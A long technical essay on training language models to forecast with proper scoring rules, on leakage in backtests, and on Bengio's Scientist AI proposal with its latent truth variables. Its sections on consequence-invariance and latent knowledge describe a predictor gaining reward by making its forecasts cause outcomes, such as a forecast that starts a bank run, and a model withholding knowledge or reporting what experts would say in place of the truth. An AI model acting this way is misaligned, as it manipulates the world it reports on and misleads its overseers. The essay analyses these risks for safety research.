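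The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose one always says 99%, the other always says 90%, and the predicted events fail to happen 5% of the time. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score, and the second gets the better log score. The first has the better Brier score when the failure rate is below 5.5%, and the better log score when it is below 4.0%.

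### Training on resolved questions

Developers can use these scores to train a model as well as to select one. The model writes several responses to each question, each ending in a probability, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that scored better than the group's average more likely. Suppose four responses give an event probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.39. Training makes the last two more likely, and the 90% response most of all, even if the evidence justified only 30%. On similar questions where the event does not happen, training makes low forecasts more likely. The model can therefore learn the right level of confidence only over many questions.

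Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found that a common version of this method made the model overconfident. This version divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, which shrinks the large penalty for a rare, confident mistake. Without other safeguards, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut this share to 7.9%, although some responses then mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish.

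*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* used questions from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on events, plus a larger number of automatically generated questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained only on questions produced automatically using news articles. The table compares these two experiments with the Brier-trained model from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Lower is better in the last two columns.

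| Experiment | Model size | Training questions | Reward | Brier score, before / after | Calibration error, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14 billion | 110,000 | Brier | 0.215 / 0.190 | 0.089 / 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | Log | 0.247 / 0.179 | 0.218 / 0.104 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 120 billion | 7,076 | Brier | 0.186 / 0.165 | 0.110 / 0.057 |

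The test questions differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The first row overstates the effect of training, because the final figure combines seven runs of the model. A single run trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone scored 0.199. In the last row, a forecaster who always forecast 27%, the share of training questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.204. Training therefore roughly doubled the model's advantage over that constant forecast.

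Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, computed over groups of forecasts with similar probabilities. An uninformative forecaster can have a low calibration error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecast that gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone guess who will win.

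The choice of reward made only a small difference. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, a second model, trained with the log score, had a lower calibration error (0.043) than the Brier-trained model and almost the same Brier score (0.1653 against 0.1648). When the researchers repeated both runs with other seeds, small differences in overall performance were unstable.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. On a tournament held by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. This is a rescaled log score on which 0 means always predicting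 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, so the average loss fell from 0.614 to 0.542 bits per question. The training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025 and the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, so some training questions may have revealed how events in the test turned out.

### Questions without a fixed list of answers

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on questions such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. It scores 2q − q² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one.

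This score is also proper, but a model trained on it alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. If a guess has a true probability c of being right, the best report is q = c, which scores c² on average. A guess with a 10% chance therefore scores only 0.01, hardly more than no guess. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11 and leaves the best value of q unchanged. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

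OpenForecaster's training set contained 52,183 questions that language models had written from news articles, plus about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. It was more accurate than Qwen3 235B but less accurate than several other large models.

### Comparison with markets and human forecasters

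Polymarket's prices were more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts on the same questions, with a Brier score of 0.151 compared with 0.190. In a simulation, the model still made a $52 profit by betting $433 against those prices. Nearly all of the profit came from questions on which the market was close to 50%, so the model's forecasts seem to have contained some information that the prices lacked.

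In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let a 35-billion-parameter model search for its own evidence during training. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 Polymarket questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The test was hard because the researchers had excluded questions whose market prices implied a nearly certain outcome, but the result is still weak evidence of forecasting skill.

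When the models could see the market price, they all moved their forecasts towards it and scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Copying the price can thus improve a score far more than training did here. It also reintroduces human opinion, although a copied opinion scores well only if it matches what happened.

Other systems have done better against people. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled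 human forecasters on its benchmark. The article, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests.

These successes provide little evidence about the value of training on outcomes, because the leading systems mostly combine general language models with research tools and special data. Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a tournament in autumn 2025, before the company had fine-tuned any model for forecasting.

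### Whether the gain carries over

The model in *Future-as-Label* trained only on automatically generated questions, but the scores in the table come from 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus. The improvement therefore carried over to questions with different authors and a different style, though both sets contained only yes-or-no questions about news events.

Training on one question format did little to improve forecasts in another. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions and another on open-ended ones, using 20,000 questions each. On open-ended questions, the average score rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after open-ended training but only to 0.004 after yes-or-no training. Open-ended training did not improve the yes-or-no forecasts. Training on a mixture of the two formats worked best overall.

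OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, three tests of knowledge and reasoning that involve no forecasting. On questions about events up to 2028, two measures of contradiction between its forecasts fell by 15% and 4%. But its probabilities for an event and for its opposite, which should add up to 100%, became less consistent.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

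Waiting for new events is slow, so most developers test models on past ones, a method called backtesting. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 can include this question only if the answer is already known, and the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way.

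Questions written from later news have a similar weakness, because newspapers report what happened more often than what did not. Nobody would think to ask whether a body would be found in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit unless police had already found one. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate. Chandak and colleagues also found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and a model trained with the answers left in became worse at forecasting.

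Search engines are another source of leakage. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to the first nine months of 2024, it returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. More subtly, a search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The pages may be old, but their ranking reflects what later became important.

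Chandak and colleagues avoided live search by using a fixed news archive, cut off a month before each question's resolution date. Afifi and colleagues filtered live search results instead, which can remove useful evidence. In one of their published transcripts, the filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open while forecasting a diplomatic meeting in June 2026.

Selecting the best-scoring of many forecasters can also reward a lucky guess when the questions share a cause. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about American policy all depend on who wins an election, and each candidate has an even chance. A forecaster who says 50% on every question loses 0.69 nats per question. One who puts 95% on a particular candidate loses 0.05 if that candidate wins and 3.00 otherwise, an average of 1.52. But if some forecasters favor each candidate, those that favored the winner will beat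 the one who said 50%. The 100 outcomes contain only one independent event, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

### Verdicts by people and panels

Contested questions rarely become training examples, because the people who build these datasets want clear answers. *Future-as-Label* discards every question that its resolver cannot settle with high confidence. Chandak and colleagues' filter rejected 60% of candidate questions, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. High scores on the remaining questions show that a model can forecast events with agreed outcomes, but they are weaker evidence about its views on disputed matters.

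A question writer can force a resolution by naming a judge, for example by asking whether a panel of palaeontologists will declare in 2030 that *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded. The best forecast is then the probability that the panel says yes. Suppose one model considers the claim 90% likely and expects the panel to be right 70% of the time. It should forecast 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Another model considers the claim only 40% likely, but expects the panel to say yes 90% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it is false. It should forecast 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. The two models will get the same score whatever the panel decides, although they disagree about whether *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded.

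The panel judges the claim and never sees the model's answer, so the score still doesn't depend on anyone approving of that answer. But it rewards predicting what the panel will say, just as likelihood on web text rewards predicting what writers say. Even ordinary questions need someone to interpret events before they can be settled, and Polymarket has settled some wrongly or controversially. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, a forecaster who knows for certain that an event will happen gets the best expected log score by forecasting it at 98%.

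### Rival answers that predict different events

Even if a question never resolves, its rival answers may imply different probabilities for events that can be checked. Suppose economists disagree about whether moderate rises in the minimum wage cause many teenagers to lose their jobs, and eight states are about to raise theirs. No single event will settle the disagreement, but forecasters can predict for each state whether official figures will show teenage employment falling over the next year compared with neighbouring states.

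In this invented example, economists who expect job losses give a fall a probability of 70% in each state. Those who expect no effect give it 40%, because employment also changes for other reasons. A fall multiplies the odds in favour of the job-loss view by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and the absence of a fall multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If employment falls in three states and not in the other five, the combined likelihood ratio is

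1.75³ × 0.5⁵ = 0.167

or about 6 to 1 against the job-loss view. Someone who started at 50% should now give that view a probability of 14%. The natural logarithm of the ratio, −1.79, is the difference between the two views' total log scores on the eight outcomes. Held-out likelihood has compared two answers to the general question without anyone ruling on it.

The calculation treats the eight outcomes as independent. If the five states without a fall share one regional economy and their figures always move together, they count as a single outcome. The ratio then becomes 1.75³ × 0.5 = 2.7, which favours the job-loss view. Recognising such connections takes knowledge of the subject, and the rival camps may also disagree about which outcomes are connected.

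The result also depends on who chooses the probabilities. If the economists who expect job losses had said 50% instead of 70%, the original eight outcomes would count against them by only about 1.3 to 1. As with the paired abstracts, each side should therefore commit before the results appear, in this case by stating its own probabilities. Both views may also be wrong, since the ratio only compares how well they predicted the outcomes.

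A forecasting system could supply the probabilities instead, but it would have to predict what would happen if each view were true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Newer systems may do better, but developers normally score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, and nobody will ever record whether the job-loss view is true. A system could forecast employment well and still be wrong about what each view implies.

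The method cannot distinguish between two views that assign the same probability to every resolvable event. Two economists might agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate but disagree about whether higher pay for the remaining workers justifies the loss. Each employment figure then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of employment data changes the odds between their views.

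## Scientist AI: recording who said what and treating truth as unobserved

Developers can score a forecasting system on a contested question only if some recorded event bears on it. But the Scientist AI proposal describes a model that would give probabilities for contested claims in general, trained on data that record who said what. An ordinary corpus contains the sentence "*Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded". In the proposed dataset, this becomes a record that a certain author wrote the sentence in a certain place on a certain date. Whether the animal was warm-blooded becomes a latent truth variable, which may help to explain why the author wrote the sentence.

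The Scientist AI proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Bengio and colleagues formulate it mathematically. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers could train an honest system by changing only the training objective and the way they process the data.

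### Assertions and direct observations

The data processing, called contextualization, turns raw text into two kinds of records. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act is a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Anything that is not clearly a direct observation is treated as a communication act by default.

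A statement that someone said something is true or false even if what they said contains no claim. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is either true or false that Bengio said it. A developer can likewise record that someone called torture wrong without first deciding whether moral claims can be true. Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument covers only statements with a definite truth value, and they do not promise that the Predictor would converge to moral truth.

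The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm, so developers must decide which records to treat as facts and which as communication acts. The paper classifies a scientific theory that someone communicates as a communication act, so the Predictor need not accept the current consensus. But LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although researchers infer this from many observations and cannot measure it directly. Few people would object to that example, but if a developer recorded a disputed claim as a fact, the Predictor would have to treat as observed something it was supposed to infer. The held-out score would not reveal the mistake if the test records had been sorted in the same way.

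Human approval can enter through the sorting of records, even if nobody rates the Predictor's answers. If the developer uses a chat model to sort them, that model's preferences will influence what counts as a fact, much as a chat model's ratings influenced which pages went into FineWeb-Edu. Recording statements as communication acts by default reduces this risk, because a claim wrongly recorded as an assertion is still open to doubt.

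### One contested claim, from raw text to a probability

Suppose a museum's website says *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded. Contextualization produces the record "The museum's website stated on 3 May 2019: *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded." If a laboratory has measured the width of the growth rings in a thigh bone, that measurement goes into the dataset as a factual observation.

A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for these records, such as "the museum checks its claims carefully." Whenever a record asserts X, the Explainer must also propose the latent statement "X is true." The Predictor then assigns a probability to each latent statement. If "X is true" were not required, training on assertions could teach the Predictor how museum websites describe dinosaurs without requiring it to estimate whether the descriptions are correct.

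The calculation might go as follows, with invented numbers. Before seeing either record, the Predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.5 and gives the museum a 0.7 probability of being careful. A careful museum states the correct side 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. Rings of the observed width occur in 80% of warm-blooded animals of this size and 30% of cold-blooded ones. Bayes' rule then gives:

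| The museum is | Probability, given both records | Probability that the claim is true in this case |
|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.761 | 0.960 |
| careless | 0.239 | 0.727 |

The answer is the weighted average, 0.761 × 0.960 + 0.239 × 0.727 = 0.904. If the museum's other claims had often conflicted with measurements, the initial probability that it was careful might have been only 0.2, and the answer would be 0.79.

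The Predictor can produce such an answer directly, in one pass through the network, or by averaging over latent statements as in the table. Real claims have too many possible explanations to list, so the Explainer samples a small number of them. A reader can also inspect these explanations. For example, someone who knows that the museum copied its text from a toy manufacturer can see that the answer relies on the museum being careful.

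### An objective with one minimum

For ordinary text, the best expected log score goes to the model that predicts each assertion as often as people make it. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective, J, that is lowest for the model with the right probabilities for latent claims as well. If P₀ is the prior and D is the dataset, the target is the Bayesian posterior

P(·) = P₀(· | D)

and the requirement is that J equals zero for this posterior and is positive for every other Predictor Q. If the posterior for the museum's claim is 0.904, a Predictor that answers 0.8 has a positive J, however well it predicts what websites write. The paper specifies this property but leaves the construction of J open. It describes training as the removal of inconsistencies, such as a direct answer of 0.8 from a Predictor whose own latent statements average to 0.904.

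The posterior depends on the prior as well as on the data. In the calculated example, the ten writers' answers fit all three world models equally well, and equal prior weights led to a probability of 0.5. If the prior gives 90% of the weight to the model in which writers are usually right and 5% to each of the others, the probability is 0.92. A Predictor with J = 0 would report the probability that follows from its prior, and would get the same log score on any further assertions under either prior.

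Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if there is too little data, the prior is bad or none of the available models is correct. They suggest a broad prior that favours shorter descriptions. They call a Predictor honest if it reports an approximation of the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

They also want the Predictor to avoid unwarranted confidence. With one possible choice of thresholds, it fails if it reports a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior for the queries people will ask. This does not protect against unwarranted confidence in the posterior itself. For example, a Predictor that reports 0.99 for a falsehood passes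 if the posterior is also 0.99.

### Selecting a checkpoint without rewarding its effects

The objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or penalise a Predictor for what happens when people see its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It rules out judging a Predictor by user ratings or by the accuracy of its forecasts after deployment, even though the second criterion seems less subjective.

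Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing next month if the published forecast is 10%, but a published forecast of 95% would start a run on the bank and raise the chance to 95%. One checkpoint forecasts 10% and another forecasts 95%. If each were deployed, their expected log losses would be 0.33 and 0.20 nats, so a developer who selected checkpoints by their log loss after deployment would prefer the one whose forecast starts the run. The log score is proper only if the forecast does not affect the event, because the proof compares different forecasts of the same distribution. Here each forecast produces a different distribution, and the forecast that makes the outcome more predictable gets the lower expected loss. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who could predict that Brazil will lose and then make the prediction accurate by playing badly.

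A held-out score on a fixed dataset avoids this problem because the records already exist when the developer computes the score, so neither checkpoint can change them. Approval-free selection is a weaker condition than consequence-invariance. The bank's failure does not depend on anyone liking the forecast, but selecting the checkpoint that better predicted the failure would still reward influence over the outcome.

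The Predictor still has to answer questions about its own effects. Let y be the bank's failure, x what is already known about the bank, and do(publish q) the act of publishing a forecast of q. A published forecast should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

so that the Predictor still agrees with it after accounting for its publication. Both 0.10 and 0.95 satisfy this condition. The training objective does not choose between them. That is left to the Scaffold, ordinary program code that decides which answers to release, and its criteria must be explicit and open to audit. It could choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which is 0.10.

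Some questions have no such forecast. If a traffic jam has a 90% chance of happening when the published forecast is below 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise, every forecast is wrong once drivers react to it. The Scaffold can then publish a forecast that differs as little as possible from the resulting probability, here by about 0.4.

Outcomes observed after deployment may enter a new dataset for a later training run. A record might show that the bank failed nine days after the Predictor's warning. The next Predictor has to explain this record and can attribute the failure to the warning, but it gains nothing from causing other banks to fail. The requirement applies only within a single training process, so a company that kept the designs with the most accurate forecasts after deployment could reintroduce the same selection between runs.

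The formal version of consequence-invariance uses symmetries between possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If a swap leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, it should not change how training updates the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves left or right at random and can be influenced by published forecasts. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn +5 into −5. It could still steer the point towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

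Invariance also doesn't guarantee safety, because a Predictor could make dangerous errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that such Predictors are rare even among those with equal loss, since serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. They give the example of a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly classified 100 of its replies to each user as safe. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure depends on it. A Predictor that misclassified one kind of reassurance as harmless could make the same error with every user.

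### Facts and shared bias as explanations of what people write

Bengio and colleagues get from assertions to truth by assuming that the best explanations of the data will usually give facts a central role. They argue that the state of the world causes people's beliefs, which cause what they write. A single fact, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure, can explain thousands of statements in different languages and journals. A model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each group of statements, which takes a longer description.

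This favours a common cause over many separate ones, but the common cause may be a shared bias. Suppose that 1,000 writers answer a yes-or-no question and 800 say yes. At one bit per answer, the record takes 1,000 bits. With a model in which one hidden factor influences everyone, it takes only 723, including one bit for the factor. That factor could be the truth or a popular textbook, with each writer's answer matching it 80% of the time. Both explanations have the same length, as did the accounts of truth and fashion in the calculated example.

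The truth-based model gains an advantage when the truth also explains measurements. Suppose ten instruments, each right 90% of the time, give nine readings that agree with the majority of writers and one that does not. The truth-based model can predict the readings from the writers' answers and encodes them in 4.7 bits. The textbook model needs 5.7 bits because it has to specify the truth separately from the textbook. A thousand assertions and ten readings therefore favour the truth-based model by only one bit. If nine of the ten readings had disagreed with the majority, the truth-based model would have been about 24 bits worse than the textbook model.

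Data on many measured claims can show how far to trust common opinion. Suppose measurements settle 100 claims and the majority was right about 95. A model that gives the majority a 95% chance of being right on each claim saves 71 bits over one that treats opinion as unrelated to truth. It would apply the same 95% to a claim that nobody has measured, unless there was reason to treat that claim differently. This is the strongest case for facts, but it depends on measured claims being a good guide to contested, unmeasured ones.

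The posterior can also contain both kinds of explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central but allow variables about what people say. Source labels could help the Predictor detect that 200 websites copied the same textbook. If it then gives the claim a probability of 0.6, the system is working as intended. The danger is that the Predictor treats the 200 copies as independent evidence and reports 0.99. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that consistency alone will not prevent this, because his models generally showed no preference for the true rule over a consistent false one.

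Bengio and colleagues call the dominance of facts an assumption that developers should test in any real system. They suggest examining the Explainer's proposals and comparing how the Predictor answers "X is true" with how it answers "this source says X". Their accuracy argument also requires that the set of possible models include a correct one and that the dataset become informative enough about what causes events.

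An earlier version of the proposal drew criticism on this last point. One objection, quoted in the discussion of the forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, was that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. A commenter agreed but thought suitable assumptions were easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right in what they say about causes. The first is uncontroversial, and the paper adopts a version of it. The second is least secure where people disagree about causes, a weakness it shares with the assumption that sources do better than chance. Records of experiments help with both, because a dataset can include the results of actions that other people took.

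### When a variable means "what people would say"

Training could give a variable called "*Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded" a different meaning, such as "a careful palaeontologist would conclude that *Tyrannosaurus* was warm-blooded". This meaning fits the data just as well as the literal one wherever careful palaeontologists are right.

This is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The problem is how to get a model to report the information it has learned when its training rewards only answers that people can check. A commenter on *Bengio's alignment proposal*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, gives the example of a model that should report whether an outcome is bad but learns to report a person's best guess about it.

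Factual observations do little to exclude the second meaning. A statement becomes a factual observation only after a measurement, computation or proof has satisfied the people or programs that prepare the data, so "a careful person with this evidence would accept X" is true of nearly every factual record. The two meanings give different answers where the instruments or the experts are mistaken, and the dataset is unlikely to record the correct answer in those cases.

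Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable with a hidden meaning would take longer to describe and would fit the rest of the data less well. The same words name the latent claim and appear in what people assert, and the variable has to agree with paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences of the claim. This should rule out arbitrary meanings. The argument is less convincing against the meaning "what an expert would conclude", because experts' conclusions also stay the same under paraphrase and translation and are mostly consistent with measurements. That meaning might also take little extra space to describe, since the Predictor already has to model experts to predict what they write.

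Their second reply is that the Explainer has to state its reasoning in ordinary language, and the objective penalises a chain of statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This makes it harder to give a plausible explanation that is unrelated to the answer. But if every statement in the chain has shifted from "X" to "experts would conclude X", the probabilities can still be consistent.

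Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem and that the network might contain beliefs it cannot express as statements. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, summarizing a talk by Bengio, describes a system that may withhold knowledge but will not lie. That assurance does not cover a variable with the wrong meaning, because the system would accurately report its probability for a different claim from the one the user asked about.

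The proposal's other safeguard is to keep several interpretations open. If the Predictor gives equal weight to two readings of a statement, and the probability is 0.3 on one and 0.9 on the other, it should report 0.6. Keeping both readings helps when deciding whether an action is safe, because the Scaffold can refuse the action if either reading makes harm too likely. But when the question is about dinosaurs, neither answer is safer. Reporting 0.6 is less misleading than reporting 0.9, but the user still doesn't learn what the evidence implies about the animal.

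### Coherence tests on existing models

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor. In November 2026, its *Research* page listed three papers, none of which reported such results, although the list omitted the paper by Bengio and colleagues. The only experiments the page described tested whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal states. The same month, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described the system as still being built. In July, LawZero (2026) had announced an NVIDIA donation of computing resources for training and evaluating its core components at scale.

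*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how existing models handle latent variables by checking whether their direct answers match averages like the one in the museum example. In one group of questions, a model read what several sources had reported and how often each had been right before. In separate conversations, it gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that a source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was careless. By the law of total probability, the first number should equal the average calculated from the others.

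Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. In the museum example, a direct answer of 0.8 would be 0.86 lower in log-odds than the average of 0.904. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting inconsistency from variation caused by wording.

| Model | Average gap | Lasting inconsistency | Average error of direct answers |
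|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

All columns are in log-odds. The second column gives more weight to large gaps than the first, so it can be higher. Its values differ reliably from zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

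The models were nearly consistent on invented problems that stated every probability. They were less consistent on questions that described the sources' reliability only in words and asked about a claim combining several linked facts, where the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Claims in real text are closer to this second kind.

Averaging over latent statements did not always help. When Gemini's direct answer differed from this average by more than 0.5, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answers had the smaller mean error in such cases. Attaching an Explainer to a model like Haiku or DeepSeek could therefore make its answers worse, which is a reason to train the probabilities of latent statements, as the proposal requires.

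Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that differ widely cannot both be close to the truth. People can therefore use the gap to detect some errors without knowing the right answer. A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is accurate, since the world models that gave *Tyrannosaurus* probabilities of 0.996 and 0.004 were each perfectly consistent.

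### Training with source labels

Source labels have also had some success in ordinary language models, which have no separate variable for truth. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned models on definitions saying which famous person an invented name stood for, along with questions and answers about these people. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that did not. They then trained the models on new definitions with the same tags but no questions. When tested, the models relied more on the new definitions with the first tag.

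The models learned which tag to trust without being told what it meant. But in this experiment, a definition counted as reliable if it agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text. If those answers had repeated a popular falsehood, the models would have learned to trust the tag on definitions that agreed with it.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a related benefit in their 2024 *Physics of Language Models* paper on knowledge capacity. Their models stored fewer facts from invented biographies when the training data also contained junk text, but marking the biographies with a tag such as a domain name recovered much of the loss. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each web page's address before its text for most of training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a normally trained one on a set of standard tasks while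 using about a third less data.

These results make it plausible that a Predictor could use source labels to learn which sources to trust, but they don't show that it would trust the right ones on contested questions. A label such as "peer-reviewed journal" predicts both accurate statements and statements that other journals will repeat, and training on text rewards a model for learning either pattern.

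### Holding out whole sources

A random split of labelled records usually puts texts from the same source in both the training and test data, so a model can predict a newspaper's position on a disputed claim from its earlier articles. Splitting by source prevents this by reserving everything from certain newspapers, journals or authors for the test.

Suppose 80% of answers to a disputed question take the majority side. Model X learns which side each known source takes, predicts it with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. For an unknown source, it assigns each side a probability of 50%. Model Y does not use the source and always assigns the majority side a probability of 80%.

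| Model | Loss on a random split | Loss on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| X: learns each source's side | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Y: expects the majority side | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The losses are in nats per answer. Model X has the lower loss on a random split and model Y on unseen sources, so splitting by source favours the model that has learned something common to all sources. What it has learned may be the truth or a bias that the sources share.

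The split also has to keep texts with the same origin together. To avoid leakage, all copies, translations and close paraphrases of a news agency report should go on the same side, whichever newspapers printed them. The test records can keep general information about a source, such as its being a medical journal from 2024, because the Predictor would have this for a new source too.

A more informative split would keep the assertions about certain claims in the training data but hold out all measurements that bear on those claims. Suppose one Predictor infers from the assertions that a claim has a probability of 0.95, and another gives it 0.2. If an instrument is right 90% of the time, they should give a supporting reading probabilities of 0.86 and 0.26, respectively. If the reading supports the claim, their losses are 0.15 and 1.35 nats. Over hundreds of claims, the score would show whether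 the Predictor can use people's assertions to predict measurements.

A developer could thus use held-out likelihood to check the Predictor's forecasts of new assertions, its estimates of source reliability, and its predictions of measurements. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle recover next-word probabilities from the Predictor, so a developer might also compare it with a language model on ordinary text. The score would not show whether training was consequence-invariant, which depends on how the developer trained and selected the Predictor.

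A Predictor might forecast instrument readings well even if its answer to "X is true" only reflects what experts would conclude. To check what the latent variable means, the developer would have to score that answer directly, using claims that experts had wrong when the training data ended and that measurements have since settled. Such claims are hard to find in large numbers. If no measurement will ever bear on a claim, the held-out data can contain only more assertions about it, so two Predictors that expect the same assertions will get the same score even if they give the claim different probabilities.
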